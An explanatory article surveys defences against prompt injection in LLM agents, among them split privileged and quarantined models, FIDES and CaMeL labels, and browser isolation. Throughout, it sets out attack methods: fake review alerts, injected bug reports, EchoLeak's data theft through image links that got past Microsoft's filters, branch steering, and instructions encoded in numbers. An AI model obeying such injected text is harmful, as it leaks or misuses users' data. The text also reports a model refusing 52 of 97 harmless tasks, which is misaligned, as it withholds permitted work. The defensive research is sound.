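The shopping agents worked in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, and tried to fulfil 500 requests for items with particular features and prices. WebShop has no customer reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. They then simulated an attacker who wants to hurt a competitor's sales. They added a fake safety alert to one review of the product the user was looking for, claiming that the product was a banned substance and telling the agent to leave the page.

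In the divided design, the quarantined model reads each review separately and returns two integers, which score how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant the review is. The privileged agent gets the median of each score and the number of reviews, which shows when a median is based on only a few.

Utility differed by three requests out of 500, so the defence did no measurable harm. But the test can't show whether two numbers preserve what is useful in a review. WebShop judges a purchase by the features and price the user asked for, and the researchers added the reviews afterwards, so an agent that ignored reviews might have scored just as well.

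For the calendar test, the researchers invented calendars for 200 people and paired the people up for 100 email exchanges. They put a secret code in the description of every event. The malicious correspondent asked for the user's whole calendar, and an attack counted as successful if the code appeared in any email from the user's agent. The ordinary agent, which had the emails and the calendar in the same context, leaked the code in 63 of the 100 exchanges.

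In the divided version, the quarantined agent reads the emails but cannot access the calendar. It returns the times on offer, each chosen from a preset list of hourly slots, and puts a description of the meeting into an opaque variable. The privileged agent compares the times with the calendar and either accepts one or proposes others. A third agent writes the reply from the user's original request and the proposed times. The division preserved utility because a list of times contains nearly everything the decision depends on.

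This design has a weakness that would not show up in a single exchange. Once the two sides agree on a time, the system copies the opaque description into the calendar entry. The privileged agent reads the calendar freely, so an instruction the correspondent planted while arranging one meeting could take effect when the agent arranges the next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests a remedy in its booking assistant, which can look up free times but cannot read event descriptions.

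### Why the bug-fixing agent lost most

The bug-fixing agents worked on 247 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source software, with tests that check each repair. Outsiders can file bug reports on such projects, so an attacker could put instructions to the agent in a report. The researchers added text to each report telling the agent to leave the bug alone and create an unrelated file.

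In the bug-fixing task, the quarantined agent reads the bug report and a read-only copy of the code, then returns a file number and a list of line numbers. A small program checks the format. The privileged agent then looks up the file, edits the code near those lines and runs the project's tests without seeing the bug report.

The rule lowered this agent's utility by 35.1 percentage points. It fixed about 36 bugs, while the ordinary agent fixed about 123. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing natural-language context. In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, a file number and three line numbers take up about 40 bits. They identify a place in the code but don't describe what is wrong there. If a user complains that a function rounds down when it should round up, the privileged agent learns only where the function is. The project's existing tests may not help either,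 because the developers would probably have noticed a bug that made those tests fail.

The figure may overstate how much the rule itself reduces utility. The tested message left out facts that the rule would allow, such as the bug's type, chosen from a preset list. The paper also leaves unclear whether the divided agent was under attack when the researchers measured its utility. If it was, some failures may have occurred because the quarantined agent obeyed the injection and reported the wrong lines.

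Hu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, recovered the loss by relaxing the rule. In their design, an Explore Agent reads the bug report and can send a Safe Agent a free-text hint of up to 100 characters before each step. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so a hint needs to supply only the missing piece. A detector screens every hint for injections. With GPT-5.2, the pair fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about as many as the undefended agent. Ordinary injections never succeeded against the pair but succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended agent, so the newer model offered little protection by itself.

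The researchers then attacked their own design. They used a model to write and refine malicious hints, and planted instructions in the bug reports for the Explore Agent to copy these hints word for word. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent copied them every time. In the full attack, the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. The attack never succeeded when the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, so luck played a part, but an attacker who can file many reports could still succeed by trying repeatedly.

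A hint of 100 keyboard characters can carry about 650 bits, enough for a sentence, compared with 40 for the file and line numbers. When Hu and colleagues varied the limit between 50 and 200 characters, longer hints improved utility but also gave attackers more room. They acknowledge that their design offers no formal guarantee. For bug fixing, a developer therefore has to choose between a strict rule that loses most of the agent's usefulness and a looser one that usually works.

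### How much a message can carry

The capacity of a typed message follows from the number of values that each field can take. If the fields have k₁, k₂, … kₙ possible values, the message carries at most

log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ kₙ bits.

Suppose each of the two review scores in the shopping example is a whole number from 0 to 10. The two scores have 11 × 11 = 121 possible combinations, so one review carries at most log₂ 121, or about 6.9 bits. Twenty reviews carry at most about 138 bits.

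An attacker would find it very hard to send text through the 138 bits, although they are enough for 17 characters of eight-bit text, such as "buy the other one". Someone who wrote one of the twenty reviews controls 6.9 bits, less than one character. Even someone who wrote all twenty could send only pairs of small numbers, which the privileged model would probably treat as scores.

If ordinary code computes the two medians, the privileged model receives at most about 8.8 bits, far fewer than 138. The median of twenty whole-number scores is either a whole number or halfway between two, so each median has 21 possible values. The 8.8-bit limit stays the same however many reviews there are.

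The median also limits how much a single false review can change the score. If nineteen reviews give a product 3 for support and a false one gives it 10, the median stays at 3. To control the score fully, an attacker must write more than half of the reviews. Jacob and colleagues assume that most reviews are free of injections, which is plausible for a popular product but less so for a new one with two reviews.

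### Numbers that spell words, and names that give orders

The claim that an integer cannot convey an instruction is too strong, because computers store text as numbers, so any sentence is also an integer. In eight-bit coding, the 26 characters of "forward the bank statement" form a 63-digit number. Jacob and colleagues define the integer type as any whole number, which would include this one. A list has the same problem, because 26 line numbers, all below 128, could spell out the phrase one character at a time.

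Language models can read character codes, so a privileged model could decode line numbers as text, though it probably would not if it expected line numbers. The rule was meant to replace guarantees that depend on a model not noticing something. The group's attacks were plain English requests, so they did not test whether a model would decode the numbers.

Developers can close the gap with ordinary code:

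- Each integer should have a range that fits its meaning. A line number cannot exceed the length of the file, and a score cannot exceed 10.
- Each list should have a maximum length.
- Where order doesn't matter, the controller should sort the list and remove duplicates, which scrambles any spelled-out message.

In the calendar design, a week of hourly slots from eight to five has 63 entries, so a sorted list without duplicates can carry at most 63 bits, one for whether each slot is on the list. If the list can be in any order, repeat slots and be any length, there is no limit to how many bits it can carry.

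The safety of choosing from a preset list depends on who wrote the list. A developer's list of bug types is safe. A list of the files in a downloads folder is fixed before the quarantined model runs, but strangers may have named the files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count file names among the things an attacker can control in their example of an assistant that organizes a user's files. Sending a file's number instead of its name helps only if the privileged model never sees the name. In the bug-fixing design, the system turns the number back into a file path and gives that path to the privileged agent, so the design is safe only if outsiders cannot add files to the project.

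For coding agents that use other people's software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert the documentation into a strict format, with method names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this, and they are probably right about most injections. But a name that short can still carry an instruction, such as "delete_all_files_then_continue", which has exactly 30 characters. The length limit makes an attack harder but still lets the attacker choose the words, which a list written by the developer would prevent.

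### False answers

Even with these precautions, a quarantined model can still send a false value in the correct format, so data-flow attacks remain possible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as a guarantee that the planner alone fixes which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Separating the two models provides this guarantee but not data-flow security, which is the guarantee that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide between branches.

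Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an attack that Google DeepMind researchers found against his pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But an attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the assistant follows the plan and sends the document to the wrong person.

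An opaque variable gives no protection here because the controller delivers the false address without anyone reading it. A typed message protects better if the quarantined model must choose from the user's existing contacts. The attacker can then misdirect the document only to one of those contacts, which is still a data-flow attack but much less useful to a stranger.

The definitions are harder to apply when a value determines which action the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues built an agent that operates a computer from a plan with many branches, written before it looks at the screen. At each branch, quarantined models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. The click was in the plan, so control-flow integrity held. The researchers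 call this branch steering and treat it as a data-flow attack, because the attacker supplied a false observation and the planner had written every available action.

A false review can likewise raise a product's score until the shopping agent buys it, even though nothing in the message resembles an instruction. The review needs no hidden commands either, because the quarantined model may treat its claims as true. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term judgment manipulation for attacks that exploit an agent's need to read data before it can decide. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not prevent such deception. Their example is an agent that trades shares based on social media, which an attacker could mislead by publishing many negative posts about a company.

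Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find this outcome tolerable for product reviews, since an injected review that earns top scores achieves no more than a well-written fake would. The comparison is reasonable, but it means the agent inherits whatever problem the store already has with fake reviews. An injection could also be harder for a person to spot than false praise, because it can be written in white text on a white background.

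How much a false value matters depends on what the privileged agent may do with it. Developers can check each field of a message for the harm that the worst permitted value would cause. At worst, the calendar agent books a meeting at a free but unwanted time, which the user can cancel, and the bug-fixing agent makes an unnecessary edit in the wrong file, which a reviewer can reject. A payment is harder to reverse, so an agent that pays invoices must confirm even a one-bit answer with a source the attacker cannot write to.

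### Secrets given to the quarantined model

Jacob and colleagues let the privileged model send any message to the quarantined model, reasoning that a model without tools can do no harm. Dongol (2026) showed in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, with proofs checked by the program Isabelle/HOL, that this holds for integrity but not for secrecy.

In one of Dongol's examples, an agent gives its quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks it to write a reply, and sends that reply to the attacker. An injection in the email cannot add a call to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, which the agent's planned call then sends to the attacker.

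Labels on data can block this leak, because the reply inherits the private label of the notes. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)* describes how separating the models blocks attacks on control flow and labels block attacks on data flow. The research systems CaMeL and FIDES use both methods. FIDES has an optional exception that lets booleans and preset choices through because their influence is limited, but its developers left it off in their evaluation.

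A one-bit message can leak private information. In another of Dongol's examples, the agent sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass a label check. The injection makes the quarantined model answer 1 only if the private notes have a certain value, and the attacker learns whether they do. Denning's one-line program leaked in the same way. An attacker who can repeat the exchange with different questions could extract a 128-bit key in 128 messages. The divided calendar agent avoids the problem because its quarantined model never sees the calendar, so it has no secret to encode.

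## Office assistants that track where data came from

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's internal data by sending one employee an email, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and copying what it finds into a language model's context.

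Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack. The attacker writes a long email that looks like a company handbook, with sections on onboarding, leave and similar subjects, and repeats the same instructions under every heading. Copilot's search is then likely to return part of the email when the employee asks about any of these subjects. Once that part is in the context alongside internal documents, the instructions tell the model to pick out the most sensitive information and add it to the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the information to the attacker.

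The attack got past three Microsoft defences. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the email addressed its instructions to the human reader and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed external links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The page loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from any other address on request. Anthropic's allowlist for Cowork had much the same weakness. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the details in June, and that the company reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

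These defences checked the wording of the email, the format of the link and the address of the image. None of them addressed the underlying problem, which was that Copilot held an outsider's email and internal files in one context from which data could be sent out. Willison (2025) had seen the same combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out in a dozen other products. If Copilot had recorded where the data in its context came from, it could have refused to load any image whose address the model had written after reading an outsider's email. That rule would have worked however the attacker worded the email or disguised the destination.

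### Labels on everything the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft research system that tracks where data came from. Every tool result has a label recording who may read the data and whether its source is trusted. A tool can label a whole result or each field separately, so an email's timestamp can count as trusted even if its text does not.

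Each secrecy level is a set of permitted readers, and a smaller set means a more secret document. Labels combine by Denning's join, so only people who may read both pieces of data may read the result.

The context also has a label, which is the join of the labels of every message in it. Anything the model writes inherits that label. One untrusted email therefore makes the whole context untrusted, along with every tool call the model requests from then on.

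Before running a call, ordinary code outside the model compares these labels with the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues build their policies from two tests:

- Trusted action: the model must have chosen the call in a trusted context. This suits calls with consequences, such as a payment.
- Permitted flow: everyone who will receive the data must be among its readers. This suits calls that send data to someone.

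An agent with only these checks would be safe but not very useful, since it would lose most of its powers as soon as it opened an email. FIDES therefore hides data in variables, as in Willison's pattern of a privileged and a quarantined model. Willison's controller hides all untrusted content, whereas FIDES hides a field only if showing it would change the context's label. The model can also inspect a variable, which copies its contents into the context and updates the context's label.

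Inspecting a variable does less harm when the variable can hold very little information. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to put the meeting in the calendar. The main model asks the quarantined model whether there is a request. Constrained decoding, which stops a model from generating anything outside a given format, limits the answer to yes or no. The main model inspects the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. FIDES has an optional exception for booleans and preset choices, which adds a value's type to its label so that a policy can check it.

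### Summarizing Project X for a manager

Costa and colleagues use the example of a user who wants a summary of recent emails about Project X sent to a manager. Call the user Emma and the manager Maria. The search returns these emails, and the system takes each one's sender and recipients as its readers:

- Amir's update to Emma and Maria: {Amir, Emma, Maria}
- Ben's update to Amir, Emma and Maria: {Amir, Ben, Emma, Maria}
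- an email to Emma and Maria from Mallory, an outsider, with a hidden instruction to forward the newest email in the mailbox to Mallory: {Emma, Maria, Mallory}

A summary of all three may go only to people in every set:

{Amir, Emma, Maria} ∩ {Amir, Ben, Emma, Maria} ∩ {Emma, Maria, Mallory} = {Emma, Maria}

If the system treats the text of every email as untrusted, FIDES stores the texts in variables, so the context stays trusted. The quarantined model writes the summary into another variable, which gets the label ({Emma, Maria}, untrusted). The main model then requests an email to Maria with that variable as its text. The call passes both tests because the main model chose it in a trusted context and Maria is one of the readers listed in the label. Mallory's instruction reached only the quarantined model, so it could at most spoil the summary.

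An agent without variables would read the emails directly, which would make its context untrusted. If it then obeyed Mallory, the call would fail both tests. If it sent the summary to Maria, the call would pass one test and fail the other, so the outcome would depend on how the policy combines them. The way the policy combines the tests also determines the outcome if the search finds a fourth email, from Priya in human resources to Emma alone. Its readers are {Emma, Priya}, which reduces the intersection to {Emma} and excludes Maria.

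| Call | Trusted action | Permitted flow | If one test is enough | If both are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send Maria the summary, emails hidden | Pass | Pass | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send Maria the summary after the model has read the emails | Fail | Pass | Allowed | Blocked |
| Forward the newest email to Mallory after the model has read the emails | Fail | Fail | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send Maria a summary that also uses Priya's email, emails hidden | Pass | Fail | Allowed | Blocked |

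In their experiments, Costa and colleagues let an email go out if it passed either test. The last row is therefore a declassification. Emma asked for the summary and no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it, so her request overrides the label. Under the stricter rule, Mallory could keep the summary from reaching Maria by emailing only Emma.

The policies in these tests have a gap, because the trusted-action test checked the decision to make a call but not the labels of the values in it. If the assistant had taken Maria's address from a note that an attacker could edit, the summary could have gone to the attacker, like the document meant for Bob in Willison's example. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter policy that would prevent this by requiring the recipient's address to be trusted.

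FIDES also treats the final answer to the user as harmless unless the developer decides otherwise, but the data stolen in EchoLeak left through the final answer. An assistant that displays images or links therefore needs to check its answers the same way it checks the emails it sends.

Even with correct policies, the guarantee covers only direct flows of data. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the private data that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because a rule against it would in effect stop an agent from writing anything public after reading anything private.

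### A plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses similar records but settles the agent's actions earlier. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, who include one of CaMeL's developers, describe how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and from these it writes a complete program in the language Python. For Emma's request, the program might be:

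```
emails = search_emails("Project X")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize the progress", emails)
send_email(to="Maria", body=summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records each value's source, the other values it depends on and who may receive it. CaMeL's developers call these records capabilities, but they work more like labels than like the tokens Hardy proposed, since they restrict where a value may go and give their holder no rights. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records of the values in the call against that tool's policy. The email policy could block sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that a policy can also require a particular value to come from a trusted source, which would protect the address in the Bob example.

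Writing the program in advance is hard for the model because its code must handle results it has not seen. An ordinary agent can call a tool, look at the result and adapt. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on two benchmarks, they had to add the exact format of each tool's output to the tool's description to get reasonable utility.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

In one of the benchmark tasks that Costa and colleagues describe, a user asks the assistant to look up a hotel in Paris and book it if its rating is above 4. Both designs can handle this: a CaMeL program puts the booking inside an "if" statement, while the model in FIDES queries the quarantined model for a true or false answer, inspects it and books the hotel only if it is true. In either design, someone who can falsify the rating can cause the booking. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this kind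 of attack, called branch steering. CaMeL's strict mode also records what a condition depended on, so a booking inside the "if" counts as influenced by the rating. A policy can then block the booking, but it will also block bookings based on genuine ratings.

The designs differ more when the user asks the assistant to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. A CaMeL program can include a branch for each kind of task its author anticipated, but it cannot add a step for an unexpected one. The model in FIDES can read the list and then plan its steps. But reading the list makes its context untrusted, so the checks block payments, bookings and other consequential calls unless a person approves them. FIDES therefore suits open-ended tasks that mainly involve reading and reporting. Neither system can safely act alone on an open-ended list from a stranger.

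How often this matters depends on the work. Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, by whether someone could list the right tool calls before seeing any data. They judged this impossible for about 20 tasks, including 16 in banking and the chat service Slack but only two of the 40 with mail, calendars and files. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it. Researchers wrote the tasks, so real offices may have a different mix.

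### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. Its attacks put instructions into data that the tools return. It scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Costa and colleagues used an attack that tells the agent exactly which tools to call. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out the attacker's instructions in 152 cases. FIDES with its policy checks off did so in 21, because nothing stopped the model from inspecting an untrusted variable and continuing.

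With its checks on, FIDES stopped every attack the researchers counted. They excluded attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, such as by adding praise for a travel destination, because FIDES does not try to prevent those. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks, but the researchers examined them and judged that none was a real injection. For instance, the scoring sometimes counts an attack as successful once the agent requests a call, even if the check then blocks it.

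The same checks also stopped every real injection when applied to an ordinary agent without variables, so the security comes from the checks, while the variables make the agent more useful. However, the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used. The result confirms that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but an office would have to label its data correctly without knowing the attacks in advance.

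The researchers' figures for tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the four environments, come to:

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, checks off | 84% | 84% |
| FIDES, checks off | 61% | 78% |
| Ordinary agent, checks on | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50% | 61% |

With its checks off, FIDES completed 6.3 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary, unprotected agent when both used o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. With GPT-4o, the gap was 23.7 points. These gaps come from having to handle variables. With the checks on, the gap grew to about 23 points with o1 and about 34 with GPT-4o. Some of the failures were intended, such as refusing to make a payment based on instructions in a file.

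Other groups that ran CaMeL on AgentDojo in 2026 found that it was secure but completed few tasks. In February, *AgentSys* reported that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but it completed only 30% of tasks, less than half as many as an undefended agent. In June, *SecureClaw* reported that an adapted version of the released code stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that turning on the policy checks reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed to 18 of 48 with each of two models. These groups were presenting rival systems and had to adapt CaMeL to their own tests. Their models and policies also differed from those in the FIDES tests, so the figures do not show whether CaMeL or FIDES is better.

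More recent models lose less utility under CaMeL. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four others. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced utility by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Adding policies would probably increase the loss, as it did on AgentDojo.

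AgentDojo's standard attacks also no longer test the newest models well. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the benchmark's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that the low rates don't show the newer models are immune, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

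### Labels that spread

A common objection to labels is label explosion, which can happen quickly, as in the Slack tasks. An ordinary agent with GPT-4o completed 93% of these tasks without the checks but 20% when Costa and colleagues turned them on, because almost any message it read made its context untrusted.

The figure was 48% with variables and the checks on. The model caused some of the remaining failures. In one task, it fetched the list of Slack channels even though the user had already named the one to use, which needlessly made its context untrusted. Better planning can prevent such mistakes, which probably explains part of o1's advantage.

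FIDES handled the spread of secrecy less well in the tests, because the researchers set it to hide data only when the data was less trusted than the context, not when it was more secret. Each private document the model read could still shrink the set of people allowed to see the context, possibly until only the user was left. After that, an email to anyone else could pass only if the model had decided to send it while the context was trusted. Hiding secret data in variables as well would slow this shrinking, but the model would see even less of what it was working on.

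A system can also work out which messages influenced an answer, generate the answer again from those messages alone, and give the new answer only their labels. Costa and colleagues mention earlier research that does this. Their framework allows it, but they kept the simpler rule.

### Who sets the labels and writes the policies

Someone has to decide whom to trust and what each tool may do, and FIDES reduces this work. In the AgentDojo tests, three general policies covered 27 tools, so a developer mainly had to choose a policy for each tool. CaMeL's policies are separate pieces of code, which can express finer rules, but each may contain a mistake. Girrens and Wang observe that CaMeL's security therefore depends on every policy being correct and complete, whereas a lattice applies one rule everywhere.

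Office software already has some of the information needed to label data, such as an email's addresses or a document's access list, but inferences from it can be wrong. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, though one of them may have shared it more widely. Trust is harder to infer, because a colleague's document may contain text copied from a website. A system could mark a document as trusted if an injection detector finds nothing in it, but the system's security would then depend on the detector.

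The labels must also stay attached to the data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that plant false data rather than instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 23.1% against CaMeL with its policies on. They got past CaMeL because a bug in its code dropped the label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's output, so the false value passed the policy check as trusted data. No attack succeeded in strict mode. The code that carries the labels is part of the trusted computing base, like the controller in Willison's pattern.

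Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of CaMeL agents in which one read a database of job applicants and another summarized the result, then asked a notification agent in plain text to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database stayed in a variable until that request, which the notification agent treated as coming from its user. Its privileged model then wrote a program that also emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by giving each request a separate compartment for data. The data keeps its labels there, and the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read it. Their interpreter also rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output.

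### Does the model enforce its own rules?

Shim, Karim and colleagues (September 2026) made a more basic criticism of FIDES in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. They wrote that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, so anyone who confuses the model can get past the policy.

Costa and colleagues describe FIDES differently. In their algorithm, the loop around the model calculates the labels and runs the policy check before every tool call. The model chooses which calls to request and which variables to open, but it cannot skip the check or change a label. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, saying it served a different purpose and did not fit their benchmark.

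But their attacks expose a limit of FIDES. In one, a woman named Emily wants her former husband's mental health diagnosis, which another person's assistant has on file. She shares a page that mixes true and false entries about him and asks the assistant to delete the incorrect ones. The assistant writes nothing private, but the entries it leaves show Emily which ones are true. FIDES does not guarantee protection against this kind of indirect flow, and its test policy for deleting a file checks only trust, not who will see the result.

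Whether the attack would work on FIDES depends on how Emily's request arrives. If it came in an email, FIDES would treat its text as untrusted and block any deletions the model chose after reading it. But FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted, so the deletions would go ahead if the assistant accepted Emily as one of its users. An assistant that answers several people would have to label each request by who made it.

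Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, also intercepts calls with ordinary code, but it leaves the final decision to a separate model, which compares the outgoing text with the protected records and decides whether it reveals any of them. This can catch indirect leaks that labels miss, and in their tests between 0 and 3.3% of the private items leaked. The model's decision is probabilistic, although the outsider cannot send text to that model directly.

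### Memory between requests

If an assistant remembers earlier work, an attack on it can take effect later. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. The attack has no effect until Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

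Their system, SPA, writes a new plan for each request, as CaMeL does, but in a much smaller language with only six kinds of step. Because the language is limited, ordinary code can work out the labels for the whole plan and reject an unsafe plan before any tool runs. After each request, SPA separately stores each result's value, its label, and a description of its format and meaning. On Tuesday, the planning model sees only the descriptions. It can include a step in its plan that retrieves the invoice, and the account number returns with the untrusted label it received on Monday.

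The description is a message from one day's planner to the next day's. An attacker cannot write in it because Monday's planner wrote it before the invoice was fetched. For the same reason, it can identify a value as an invoice from Acme but cannot include anything about the invoice's contents.

With the check on, SPA would reject Tuesday's payment because the payment tool requires a trusted account number. It would refuse to pay a genuine invoice for the same reason. The label records that an outsider supplied the number, not whether it is right, so someone still has to compare it with Acme's known account.

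Girrens and Wang measured how much such refusals reduced the useful work SPA completed. Running on gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without the label check and 29.0% with it. They also rewrote the tasks as conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests needed earlier results. In these conversations, the check lowered utility from 62.5% to 35.3%. The memory itself worked well. With the check on, later plans retrieved the right result about 90% of the time when an earlier request had stored one.

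The test provides little evidence about attacks through memory. In the conversations, only 0.3% of attacks succeeded without the label check and 0.2% with it. When Girrens and Wang let later planners read the stored values, which should have made such attacks much easier, the rate was only 0.6%. They acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks target the current request and are rarely designed to plant something for later.

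### How often a person has to approve

Comparisons of utility so far may be unfair to labeled agents. Researchers usually compare a labeled agent that gets no human help with an ordinary agent that is allowed to do anything. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), a Microsoft group that includes most of the FIDES team, point out that real products often ask the user before taking a consequential action. They propose counting the approvals each agent needs, assuming that an ordinary agent must ask before every consequential action and a labeled one only when a call fails its policy check.

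Prudentia is an agent built on top of FIDES. FIDES does not show its model the policies, so the model may open a variable even when this will block its later calls. Prudentia includes the policies in the tool descriptions and shows the model the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. Prudentia uses the same policy checks as FIDES.

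With o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before consequential actions | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels make an agent more useful because they identify the actions that do not need a person's attention. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger with the newer o4-mini, where it needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES. However, it completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%.

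The study assumes that people approve harmless actions and stop malicious ones. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers makes that doubtful, even for users who see few prompts. Labels are more helpful when they are used to block a call outright than when they are used to prompt a tired user for a decision.

Prudentia avoids some approval requests by letting the model ask the user to endorse the contents of an untrusted variable before opening it. If the user agrees, the system treats the contents as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a consequential call. Endorsing the email takes one approval instead of ten. The researchers did not offer a similar shortcut for releasing secrets, because whether private information should be shared depends too much on the recipient and the occasion.

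The single question is more convenient but riskier. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list in white text on a white background. A user who approves each call would see a separate request for the eleventh action and might notice that it does not belong. But a user who endorses the email would have to spot the hidden item in the text, and if they missed it, the policy check would treat the attacker's instruction as trusted.

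## Browser agents and the separation between websites

A person with a bank's page open in one browser tab can usually visit a stranger's page in another tab without putting the account at risk. This is largely due to the same-origin policy, a rule that stops a script on one website from reading or changing another website's pages. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a page's address. When a script on page k tries to read data from page s, the browser allows it only if

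(scheme, host, port) of k = (scheme, host, port) of s

A shop's page therefore has a different origin when loaded over http than over https, and moving it to another subdomain changes its origin again. The policy also covers iframes, which display one page inside another, such as an advertisement on a news page. Neither page can read the other unless the other page's owner allows it.

Site isolation adds a second barrier in case an attacker finds a bug in the browser. Chrome gives each site its own renderer, the process that displays pages and runs their scripts. A site is slightly broader than an origin, because subdomains of one registered domain can share a renderer. A privileged browser process handles files, network traffic and messages between the other processes. An attacker who takes over one renderer gets that site's data, but normally needs another bug to reach anything else.

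Both mechanisms restrict code that websites supply, but not users, who may copy text from any page into any other, because a person who does this presumably means to. An agentic browser, which has an agent built in, does the copying and pasting for the user. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, gives the example of BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, with a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another. The user asks for an email that summarizes the article. The agent reads the article, sends its text to a language model on an outside server, and types the summary into Gmail. Neither page's scripts have read the other page, so the browser has nothing to block. An agent confined to one origin could not do this task.

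### How data moves through a browser agent

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits (each origin separately), and the wider internet. It lists four ways data can wrongly cross between zones. The company tested several products but does not name them because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure.

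| Movement of data | What Trail of Bits got agents to do |
|---|---|
| From the internet into the conversation | Claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon |
| From a website with the user's data into the conversation | Read the user's name on a page that greeted them |
| From the conversation into a website | Log the user in to an account the attacker controlled |
| From the conversation out to the internet | Open an address that contained the user's name |

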